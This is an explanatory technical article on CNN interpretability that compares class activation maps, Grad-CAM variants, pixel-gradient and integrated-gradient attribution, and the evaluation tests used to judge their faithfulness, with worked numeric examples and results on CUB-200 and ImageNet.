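# Class activation maps, pixel attribution and superpixels: which best locates the image regions a CNN relies on

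## What it means to locate the region a CNN relies on

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes. It returns a label and a confidence, but doesn't show which part of the image produced them. Researchers have built many methods to find that part, and most draw a map over the image that is brighter where the content mattered more. The maps often disagree. In an invented but typical example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. A class activation map, which comes from the network's last convolutional layer, highlights a blurry area over the head. A pixel attribution method scores the importance of each pixel, and the high scores are scattered along the edges of the bird and the bark. A superpixel method divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, scores each patch as a unit,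 and picks out a piece of barred wing.

Researchers disagree about which of these three families best locates the image regions a CNN relies on. The disagreement comes partly from the methods and partly from the phrase "relies on", which can mean several things.

### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter responds strongly wherever its pattern appears, such as an edge in an early layer or perhaps an eye or a stretch of barred feathers in a late one. The grid of values that one filter produces for an image is called a feature map. Each layer takes the previous layer's feature maps as input, so a single cell in a late map depends on a wide area of the photograph, and the grid gets coarser in later layers. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), which introduced class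 activation maps, used networks whose last convolutional layer had 1,024 feature maps of 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 cells each.

Then the network discards position. Global average pooling replaces each feature map $k$ with a single number $F_k$, its average over all cells. Every class $c$ has its own output weights $w_k^c$, one per feature map, and the class score (or logit) is the weighted sum

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k .$$

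A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} .$$

A high woodpecker score therefore means that the image contains a lot of certain patterns, but it doesn't show where they are. Some older CNNs instead pass the last feature maps through fully connected layers, in which every value feeds every unit, so it is harder to trace how each position affects the score. All three families of methods are meant to recover the lost position, using different calculations.

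### Four meanings of "the important region"

The important region can mean the region that raises this particular network's score. In this sense, a woodpecker's head matters if hiding it lowers the woodpecker score. Fixed-network tests measure this by hiding or keeping a region, running the altered image through the same network without retraining it, and recording how the output changes. Proofs and controlled experiments also address this meaning, since they compare a map with a network whose workings the experimenter already knows. The important region may be one the network should not rely on. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (Kenny, Delaney and Keane, 2023) shows a photograph of a zebra that a network labelled "fence". The paper's superpixel method traced the label to blue background and grass. If the method is right, those were the important regions,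 even though neither is part of a fence.

A region can also raise a class's score without affecting which class the network chooses. Suppose the network gives the photograph 12 for red-bellied woodpecker and 11 for the closest rival species. The beak contributes 4 to both scores, while the red crown contributes 2 to the woodpecker score and nothing to the other. (This is a simplification, since the parts of an image interact inside a real network.) Covering the beak lowers the scores to 8 and 7, which cuts the woodpecker score by a third but leaves the label unchanged. Covering the crown instead changes the scores to 10 and 11, so the label switches to the rival species. The beak therefore contributes more to the woodpecker score, but only the crown separates the two species. The crown is a discriminative region, a part of the image whose content moves the network's score towards one class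 rather than others, and it may be much smaller than the bird. Under softmax, the ratio of the two classes' probabilities is $P_a / P_b = e^{S_a - S_b}$, so adding the same amount to both scores leaves the ratio unchanged.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish the question "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?". They object that the usual fixed-network tests follow one target class, and so do not measure whether a map separates that class from a similar one. They propose tracking the gap between two classes' probabilities as the tester hides more of the image. The choice of which output to record also matters in the usual tests. Kenny and colleagues recorded the logit of the predicted class, which leaves out the scores of competing classes. Other testers record the probability, which includes every competing class's score in its denominator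 but does not separate them.

A third meaning concerns the regions from which any network could learn the class, not just the original one. In a retraining test, the tester hides or keeps the chosen regions throughout the training images, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. The best-known version is ROAR, the remove-and-retrain benchmark of Hooker and colleagues. The accuracy reflects the information left in the images, which can differ from what the first network used. If the first network looked only at woodpeckers' heads, but the wings identify the species just as well, a network trained on images with the heads hidden will learn the wings. Accuracy will hardly drop, even though a map that marked the head correctly located what the first network used. Hiding a region that the first network ignored may also lower accuracy, if the second network would have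 learned from it.

Finally, people often take the region a CNN relies on to mean the region the object occupies. Many datasets include boxes or outlines that human annotators drew, and a tester can check a map against them. The pointing game, for instance, counts how often the brightest pixel of a map falls inside the annotated region. Such tests are easy to run and understand, but a network may use only part of the object, or none of it. Some of Zhou and colleagues' maps cover only the head of a hen or the plates of a barbell, and for the action "brushing teeth" the highlighted region is the toothbrush rather than the person.

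A map that misses the object may still correctly show what the network relies on. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to sort brain scans into three tumour types. It classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the brightest pixel of its maps, made with a descendant of class activation maps called Grad-CAM, lay inside the tumour outline in fewer than 13% of those scans. Either the maps were wrong or the network was using something outside the tumour, and the pointing game cannot distinguish between the two. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work on the same dataset had shown that tumour type can be predicted from non-tumour information, including cues from how the curators chose representative slices.

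Akter and colleagues then trained a second version of the network with an added objective that rewards consistent maps when the image is flipped or cropped. Its pointing-game score across all tumour types was 36.02%, compared with 27.24% for the first version. Of three fixed-network measures, one improved from 0.73 to 0.78, one worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and one stayed at 0.57. The experiment shows that the pointing-game score can rise without consistent improvement on the fixed-network measures, but it used only one dataset, one architecture and one random seed, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

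### Masks, random baselines and faithfulness

To hide or keep a region, a tester needs a mask, the set of pixels to remove or keep. To make one from a heatmap, the tester chooses a fraction of the image and takes the pixels with the highest values. Elisha and colleagues vary this fraction from 10% to 90% in steps of ten and summarise the whole curve. Superpixels are ready-made patches, which complicates the comparison because it is unfair if one method hides more of the image than another. Kenny and colleagues therefore took a superpixel first and then cut a region of equal size from the brightest part of each heatmap.

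The tester also has to choose what replaces the hidden region, such as black, blur or a less conspicuous filling. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists this among the choices that affect the results of such tests, along with the size of the hidden units and whether the tester follows the predicted class or the true one.

Covering almost any tenth of a photograph may lower the score a little, so a drop alone is weak evidence that the network relies on the covered region. The test therefore needs a random baseline, a mask of the same area as those under test but chosen without looking at the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) includes such a control, an arbitrary ranking of the pixels, to show how well an uninformative map would do. If a method cannot beat this baseline, the test gives no evidence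 that it locates the regions the network relies on, however sensible its maps look.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper is about language, but the distinction also applies to images, where faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the network uses. A map that highlights a woodpecker's head is plausible to any birdwatcher, but it is faithful only to the extent that the network uses the head.

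Definitions of faithfulness vary in strictness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* requires a map to identify every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Akter and colleagues ask only whether the regions that a map ranks as important affect the output under a specified intervention. The weaker definition is more practical because nobody has an independent list of everything that influences a large network, but each result holds only for the intervention that produced it. Recent work tends to separate faithfulness from agreement with annotations. For example, *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) scores faithfulness and localization as separate criteria.

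### Birds and mixed scenes

Much of the comparative evidence comes from two collections of photographs. The first is Caltech-UCSD Birds 200, or CUB-200, which covers 200 bird species. Welinder and colleagues made it for the study of "subordinate" categories, meaning subdivisions of a broader category. Their 2010 report, *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200*, describes images from Flickr with a box, a rough outline and attributes for each bird. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), describes a second edition that roughly doubled the number of images per species and added the positions of 15 body parts. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists 6,033 images for the 2010 edition and 11,788 for the 2011 one. With the usual division into training and test images, the older edition has about 15 training photographs per species and the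 newer has about 30, a difference that could well affect accuracy after retraining.

Studies do not always cite the edition of the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset they used. Zhou and colleagues used the 11,788 images from the 2011 edition but cited the 2010 report. Kenny and colleagues write "CUB-200" and also cite the 2010 report, which leaves it unclear which edition they used. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) cites the 2011 report. Conflicting citation instructions may partly explain this. The library record for *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* includes a request to cite the 2010 report, while the dataset's own web page includes a request to cite the 2011 report.

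On that page Caltech also warns that the 2011 images overlap with ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have seen some of the test images. This complicates retraining tests that start from pretrained weights, because the network may have seen the intact version of a photograph before the tester hid its most informative region.

ImageNet, in the version these studies use, has 1,000 classes and more than a million images. Its creators took class names from WordNet, a database of English words, entered them into search engines, and showed the resulting images to crowd workers. The workers only confirmed whether a given class was present, so each photograph has one label however many things it contains. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues examined 10,000 of the images and found objects from at least two classes in 2,156 of them.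 In 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the labelled one.

A newer count by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, is higher. They relabelled the whole validation set and found several valid labels in 33.3% of images, no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8%, and a wrong original label in about 12%. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt. Wrong labels affect tests that measure accuracy more than they affect tests that follow whatever class the network predicted.

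The two collections make different demands on a map. All birds share the same basic parts, and CUB-200 has twenty classes of sparrow. Wah and colleagues note that some pairs of species are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers. The region that distinguishes two species is usually a detail within the bird. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) searches for the region that would change a network's prediction from one species to another. It found a red spot in one photograph and the texture of the wings in another, and the regions it found lay inside the bird's outline 97% of the time. A map that covers the whole bird will therefore score well against an outline without showing which detail distinguishes one sparrow species from another.

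In a scene with several objects, the first task is to pick the right one, and a coarse map may be good enough for that. Redundancy is a harder problem, because if the computer mouse is hidden, the keyboard and desk may still support the label. Kenny and colleagues suspect that this is why hiding a small region of an ImageNet photograph had little effect with any of the methods they tried.

A network may even predict the label from context. Tsipras and colleagues describe photographs labelled "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet, in which annotators take the military uniform to be the main object. Networks still tend to predict "pickelhaube", probably because uniforms are common in photographs of that class while the helmet is rare in photographs of uniforms. If so, a map that highlighted the uniform would be faithful to the network but miss the labelled object. ImageNet also includes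 24 breeds of terrier, so an average over all its classes mixes scenes full of different objects with distinctions as fine as those between species of sparrow.

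## How class activation maps are computed

After global average pooling the network only adds up weighted averages, and the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. Zhou and colleagues used this to recover the position that pooling discards. Write $A_{ij}^k$ for the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $Z$ for the number of cells. The class score is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k\right) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k\right).$$

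The last bracket is the class activation map, or CAM:

$$M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k .$$

It has one number per cell, and the class score is the average of these numbers, so each cell has an exact share of the score, $M_{ij}^c / Z$. (In their formulas Zhou and colleagues add up the cells instead of averaging them, which changes only the scale. They also set the bias, a constant that many networks add to each class score, to zero. With a bias, the map averages to the score minus that constant.)

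Take two feature maps on a grid of two by two cells, with output weights 1 and 0.5:

$$1 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \cdot \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The mean of the CAM is 6/4 = 1.5, which equals the class score the network computes by pooling. Both feature maps average 1, so the score is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The two pooled values are identical even though one filter responded strongly in a single cell and the other weakly in two. The CAM keeps that difference and assigns two thirds of the score to the top-left cell.

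Each class has its own weights on the same feature maps, so each class has its own CAM. For one photograph of a domed building, the CAM for "dome" covers the round upper part, while the CAM for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

The shares are exact only for the class score. Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *CAPE* that the shares don't carry over to the probability, because the softmax of an average is not the average of the softmaxes. CAM also doesn't show how the earlier layers produced a cell's value, which depends on more than the patch of photograph beneath it.

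### Grad-CAM

CAM needs a network whose output weights act directly on the pooled feature maps. VGG16, an older CNN, has fully connected layers in between, so no single weight links each feature map to each class. Zhou and colleagues adapted such networks by removing the fully connected layers, adding global average pooling and retraining. On ImageNet this raised the error of their VGG network from 31.2% to 33.4%, and that of AlexNet, a still older CNN, from 42.6% to 51.1%. This loss of accuracy may be tolerable, but the map describes the rebuilt network, which is a more basic drawback for anyone who wants to know what the original relied on.

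Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the rebuilding by taking the weights from gradients. The gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A_{ij}^k$ is the rate at which the class score changes when the value in one cell of one feature map changes slightly. Grad-CAM averages these gradients over the cells to get one weight per feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

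$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\right).$$

On a network with global average pooling, the score depends on each $A_{ij}^k$ only through the term $w_k^c A_{ij}^k / Z$. The gradient is therefore $w_k^c / Z$ in every cell, and so is the average of the gradients. Grad-CAM's weights are CAM's weights divided by $Z$. In the example, $Z$ is 4 and Grad-CAM gives

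$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

which looks the same as the CAM once the software rescales each map to its own brightest value.

Removing negative values matters when some feature maps lower the class score. If the second weight were −0.5, the CAM would have 4 in the top-left cell, −1 in both right-hand cells and a mean of 0.5. Grad-CAM would show only the top-left cell. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features that raise the score because they reasoned that negative areas probably belong to other classes in the photograph, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well. However, the displayed values no longer average to the score, and a viewer can't distinguish a cell that lowered the score from one that had no effect. People often remove negative values from CAMs too before displaying them.

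When further layers follow the feature maps, the gradients can vary between cells and between images, because the later layers may respond to combinations of features or to their position. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the averaged gradient as a "partial linearization" of those later layers, meaning that it treats them as if they were a plain weighted sum. Suppose a 2×2 feature map has the value 4 in the top-left cell and zeros elsewhere, and the gradient is 1 in the top-left cell, −1 in the top-right and 0 in the bottom two. The average gradient is zero, so this feature map contributes nothing to the Grad-CAM map, although increasing its one active value would raise the class score. The map also no longer divides the class score exactly among the cells. For some CAM methods, there are proofs that the map can highlight regions the network doesn't use.

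Grad-CAM generalises CAM, but whether anything is lost depends on the network. On ResNet50, which has global average pooling before its output layer, the two methods differ only in scale and clipping. On VGG16, Grad-CAM can explain the network without modifying it, but only approximately.

### A coarse grid enlarged to image size

For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, ResNet50's last feature maps have 7 × 7 cells, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 cells, each 16 pixels wide. A bird's head 30 pixels across could fit inside a single ResNet50 cell, and then no CAM from that layer could separate the crown from the beak. A larger input gives more cells. Chowdhury and colleagues used bird photographs of 448 × 448 pixels and got 14 × 14 cells from ResNet50.

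To lay the map over the photograph, the software enlarges the map, usually by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the values of the nearest cells. Halfway between a cell with the value 4 and a neighbour with the value 1, the enlarged map has the value 2.5. A single bright cell on a 7 × 7 grid becomes a soft blob up to 64 pixels wide. The blob's smooth edge comes entirely from the interpolation and doesn't show where the bird's crown ends. Smoothness can also raise a method's score in retraining tests.

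Finer grids seem to help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues compared the original GoogLeNet, which has a 7 × 7 grid, with a version that had a 14 × 14 grid because they had removed some layers. For each of the network's top five predictions, they kept the cells above 20% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. An image counted as an error if none of the predictions had both the right class and a good enough box. The error was 49.3% with the coarser grid and 43.0% with the finer one, even though the modified network was slightly worse at classification. The modified network also had an extra convolutional layer, so the grid may not explain the whole difference.

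A CAM covers a broad area of the object partly because of how the network is trained. Average pooling gives a higher score when a feature responds over every relevant part of the object, whereas max pooling keeps only the largest value in each feature map, so one strong response is enough. When Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet both ways, the classification errors were almost equal, at 35.0% with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling, but the localisation error was higher with max pooling, at 45.3% compared with 43.0%.

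Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer, and earlier layers offer a finer grid. But they respond to simpler patterns, and Selvaraju and colleagues report that in ResNets the maps separate classes much less well closer to the input. To add detail, they also multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a pixel-level gradient map. For a photograph labelled "tiger cat", Grad-CAM alone highlights the cat, while the product also shows its stripes.

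### Other ways to choose the weights

Many later members of the CAM family keep the weighted sum and change the weights. Grad-CAM++, from 2018, was a response to photographs with several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM often highlights only one of them or part of one. Its weights are

$$\alpha_k^c = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^{kc} \max\left(0, \frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right),$$

where $Y^c$ is a score for the class and the coefficients $a_{ij}^{kc}$, which come from higher derivatives of that score, let some cells count more than others. The clipping happens earlier than in Grad-CAM: negative gradients disappear before the sum, so on a pooled network a feature map with a negative output weight contributes nothing at all. In the example with the weight −0.5, Grad-CAM still subtracts the second feature map from whatever else is in those cells. Grad-CAM++ ignores it, so a region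 that contains evidence both for and against the class can look brighter than its net effect on the score.

Score-CAM (2020) uses no gradients. It enlarges one feature map to image size, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the areas where the filter responded stay visible. It then runs this masked photograph through the network. The weight is the resulting class score minus the score for a blank image:

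$$\alpha_k^c = S_c(x \circ H_k) - S_c(x_{\text{blank}}),$$

where $H_k$ is the enlarged feature map and $\circ$ is multiplication pixel by pixel. The procedure repeats for every feature map, of which ResNet50 has 2,048 in its last layer. On the hardware that Chowdhury and colleagues used, a CAM for one bird photograph took about 150 milliseconds and a Score-CAM 15 seconds.

Each Score-CAM weight measures the effect of an actual change to the image, which is an advantage over gradients. However, the mask darkens much of the image, and the network may respond to the darkening itself. The procedure also resembles the fixed-network tests that keep the highlighted region and hide the rest, so a good result on such a test is less surprising for Score-CAM than for CAM.

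The feature activation map (FAM) helps users compare an image with a similar training example. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, paired a neural network with a system that retrieves such examples. Most methods of this kind compare raw activations. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) explains that the twin-system approach instead compares contributions, which are activations multiplied by their weights for the predicted class. On a pooled network, the contribution of feature map $k$ is $w_k^c F_k$. According to *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), a FAM shows the feature with the largest positive contribution. The user sees it on both the new image and the retrieved example, and can check whether the two match.

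In the worked example the contributions are 1 × 1 = 1 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The FAM therefore shows only the first feature map, with its single active cell, and leaves out the right-hand column that supplies a third of the score. With hundreds or thousands of feature maps, the largest contribution may be a small part of the total. That may be why Kenny and colleagues found FAM less accurate than CAM in 2023, when they ran what they describe as its first comparative test. They add that FAM works only with certain architectures and can't isolate several features separately. (The name is ambiguous: *FAM*, a later paper, uses it for a separate method called Feature Activation Mapping, which explains a network's internal features when an image fits none of its classes.)

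### Features that two classes share

A bright cell in a CAM may mark a feature that raises two species' scores equally, like the woodpecker's beak in the earlier example. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue-bodied birds that differ mainly in wing colour. The output weights of two such species are similar, so the weighted sums of the same feature maps are too. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the CAMs for the two species were nearly identical, and both concentrated on the body.

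Adding a second class to the two-by-two example shows the same effect. If the first feature map responds to a blue body and the second to the wing colour, and the rival species has weights 0.9 and 0, then the rival's CAM is 3.6 in the top-left cell and zero elsewhere, with a mean of 0.9. The top-left cell is the brightest for both species, but it contributes only 0.1 to the 0.6 gap between their scores. The right-hand column contributes the other 0.5, although it looks faint in the first CAM and is zero in the second.

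The brightness of a shared feature is also partly arbitrary. Suppose someone adds 2 to the weight that every class has on the wing feature. All the class scores rise by the same amount, so the probabilities stay exactly the same for every photograph. The CAM of the first species, however, changes to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 5 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its brightest cells are now in the right-hand column. Two networks can therefore agree on every probability and still have CAMs that point to different places. The difference between the two species' CAMs, before any clipping, is the same in both networks.

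CAM divides up the score of only one class, so it can't show why the network predicted that class over another. Better gradients or finer grids won't remove this limit, because answering that question requires including the other class in the calculation.

### Maps that compare classes

Finer-CAM does this with the weights the network already has. It applies Grad-CAM to the difference between two class scores, $S_c - \gamma S_d$, where $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. Because gradients of a difference subtract, the new weights are simply

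$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\, \alpha_k^d .$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and on CAM's scale, the two-by-two example gives 0.4 in the top-left cell and 1 in each right-hand cell, so the wing feature stands out. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the default of Zhang and colleagues, the top-left cell is 1.84 and remains the brightest. The choice of $\gamma$ thus balances showing the object against showing the difference. By default, the method also averages the weights over the three most similar classes. It has to subtract before removing negative values, and Zhang and colleagues show that subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a noisier picture.

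Finer-CAM was tested by masking the 5% of image pixels that were brightest in the map and measuring how far the probability of the target class fell relative to that of the most similar class. On CUB-200, this relative drop rose from 0.101 with Grad-CAM to 0.112 with Finer-CAM on one network, and from 0.124 to 0.151 on a second. The usual deletion measure, which hides progressively more of the image and follows only the target class, barely differed between the methods. It was 0.024 for both on the first network and 0.171 against 0.165 on the second (lower is better). The share of the map's total value that fell inside the bird's bounding box rose from 0.582 to 0.629 on the first network.

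The gains in relative drop are consistent but modest, and the measure favours Finer-CAM because both depend on the gap between similar classes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this for the case where Finer-CAM compares the target with the network's second choice. On another bird dataset, that comparison gave a relative drop of 0.198, compared with 0.174 for plain Grad-CAM, while a comparison with the fourth choice gave no gain. Their networks were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and they report no ImageNet results. The formula applies equally to a CNN, but the gain might differ in size.

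Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare the image with other images instead of comparing two sets of output weights. They collect the pooled features of a reference group, such as photographs of a rival species, and look for the combination of features that best separates the new image from that group. The weights are

$$w^* = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat{\mu}),$$

where $z$ is the list of pooled features of the new image, $\hat{\mu}$ is the average of the reference group, and $S_v$ measures how much the features vary within the group. Roughly, a feature gets a large weight if its value in this image is far from the reference average and the reference images agree closely with one another on it. The map is again the weighted sum of the feature maps.

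On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the average features of similar classes as the reference group. With ResNet50, the overlap between DiffCAM's map and the object box was 0.534, about the same as for Grad-CAM (0.528) and LayerCAM (0.535), a variant that weights each cell separately. They also replaced the most highlighted pixels in 1,000 images with averages of their neighbours and measured the fall in probability. They describe DiffCAM's result as competitive with other methods. On CUB-200, they checked whether the map marked the body parts that distinguish a bird from a similar species. Precision was 0.61 and recall 0.17, against 0.60 and 0.16 for GALORE, an earlier method for such comparisons. They didn't include ordinary CAM in the bird test, so the results don't show whether DiffCAM finds distinguishing parts better than CAM does.

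DiffCAM can also highlight features that a classifier doesn't rely on, because the formula for $w^*$ doesn't contain the output weights. A feature that separates the two groups of photographs but has a weight of zero for every class can be bright in the map without affecting the label. Li and colleagues present this independence from predictions as an advantage, which it is for networks without classes. In a classifier, the map shows a difference that the network's features encode, but the output layer may not use it.

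CAPE changes the network so that the map is part of the prediction, as CALM did in 2021. CAPE adds the bias back to the CAM values and applies a softmax across classes in each cell, which gives the cell its own class probabilities. A second softmax, across cells, weights each cell according to its average value over all classes. A cell's contribution to a class is its probability for that class multiplied by its weight, and these contributions add up to the probability that the new output layer assigns to the class.

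The softmax within each cell reduces the brightness of shared features. In a two-class example, if a cell has a CAM value of 8 for both species, each gets a probability of 50%. If another cell has a value of 2 for the first species and 0 for the second, the first species gets 88%. In the first species' map, CAM would show the first cell four times as bright as the second. In CAPE, the first cell can still get a large weight from the second softmax, but it contributes equally to both species.

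Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on ResNet50 with CUB-200 and ImageNet. They measured how much the maps for the network's top two classes overlap. They also measured how far the confidence falls, as a share of its original value, when only the highlighted area is visible and when that area is hidden. They ran the same tests on μ-CAPE, a version that restores the shared regions. The table gives the results, in per cent, for CAPE layers fitted to an already trained network.

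| Method | Overlap, CUB | Drop when kept, CUB | Drop when hidden, CUB | Overlap, ImageNet | Drop when kept, ImageNet | Drop when hidden, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 75.9 | 21.2 | 67.4 | 84.4 | 12.6 | 49.2 |
| Score-CAM | 81.9 | 16.3 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 8.5 | 52.6 |
| CAPE | 13.4 | 22.2 | 68.7 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 59.7 |
| μ-CAPE | 66.6 | 15.9 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 12.7 | 55.9 |

CAPE greatly reduces the overlap, but keeping only the region it highlights lowers the CNN's confidence slightly more than with CAM on bird images and clearly more on ImageNet. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the missing shared regions, which support the class even though they don't distinguish it, and the better figures for μ-CAPE fit that explanation. But a small overlap proves only that the two maps differ, not that the highlighted details decide between the classes.

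In the full comparison, Grad-CAM has an overlap of exactly 100% on both datasets. This looks like an error, because on ResNet50 it should have the same overlap as CAM. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ also have 100%, so the software may have used the same class twice for the gradient-based methods. The CAM figures don't depend on gradients, so they are probably sound.

The comparison between CAPE and CAM also involves two different classifiers. Fitting the CAPE layer lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 82.1% on CUB-200 and from 76.1% to 74.4% on ImageNet, and it made the predictions less confident. For one photograph of a German shepherd, the original network gave the correct breed a probability of 73.9%, and the CAPE layer gave it 32.9%. The two classifiers sometimes choose different labels for the same photograph, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the original classifier's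 decisions.

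## How pixel attribution and superpixel methods are computed

Pixel attribution avoids the coarse grid of class activation maps by carrying the calculation back through the earlier layers to the image, so each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph gets its own score. Superpixel methods work with patches of intermediate size. Most of them hide some patches, run the altered photograph through the network and record the output, without using the network's inner layers.

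### Gradients at the pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a classifier whose class score is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values. The size of each weight then shows how strongly its pixel influences the score. A CNN is more complicated, but for small changes $\delta$ to a given image $x$, a weighted sum is a good approximation:

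$$S_c(x+\delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

The gradients take the place of the weights. A pixel $p$ in a colour photograph has three values, for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute gradient of the three:

$$M_p = \max_{q}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{p,q}}\right| .$$

A single backward pass, which works back from the class score through every layer, gives the gradients for all pixels at once.

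Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a viewer of the finished map can't tell evidence for the class from evidence against it. However, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that discarding the sign gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest that the sign depends more on the lighting than on the object, since brightening a dark ball on a light background may lower the score for "ball", while brightening a light ball on a dark background may raise it.

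Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Most of the CNNs in these experiments contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient gets through a ReLU only if the value $a$ that entered the unit on the forward pass was positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added the condition that the signal $R_{\text{out}}$ coming back from the later layers must be positive too:

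$$R_{\text{in}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{out}} & \text{if } a > 0 \text{ and } R_{\text{out}} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Springenberg and colleagues used guided backpropagation to see which patterns activate a unit deep in the network. The method blocks signals from units that reduce that activation. The resulting images are much sharper than plain gradient maps, but Springenberg and colleagues note that they aren't true gradients.

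Suppose a pixel feeds two active ReLUs with the same value, and the class score is the first unit's output minus the second's. The pixel then has no effect on the score, and its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Guided backpropagation keeps the +1 and discards the −1, so it gives the pixel a value of 1. Grad-CAM++ has a similar weakness because it also discards negative gradients before summing. In photographs with two objects, guided backpropagation seemed the worst of the four methods Smilkov and colleagues compared at telling the two objects' classes apart, although they judged this by eye.

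### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can be zero even for a pixel that matters a great deal. For example, a network with one input might have the score $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises with $x$ up to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, although setting it to zero would remove the whole score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function, in slightly different notation, to argue that plain gradients are unsuitable for attribution. Guided backpropagation has the same problem because it also stops at any ReLU that is switched off for the image.

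Something similar happens at the softmax, where the gradients of a class's probability shrink as the network becomes more confident. The gradient with respect to the class's own score is $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is 0.25 when the probability is 50% but only about 0.01 when it is 99%.

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ that contains no information, usually a black one. It fades the photograph in from the baseline, computes the gradient at every stage and adds the gradients up:

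$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the network's output for the class. In the example the baseline is 0, and the input passes through every value from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole score.

The software approximates the integral with an average over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5% of the exact value. The exact attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so a user can check the approximation by comparing its sum with that difference. This property, called completeness, resembles the way a CAM divides the class score among its cells, but integrated gradients divide the difference from the baseline score among pixels.

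Integrated gradients also depend only on the function the network computes, not on how its layers compute it. The two networks in the earlier two-species example have different CAMs but always output the same probabilities, so their integrated gradients of the probability would be identical.

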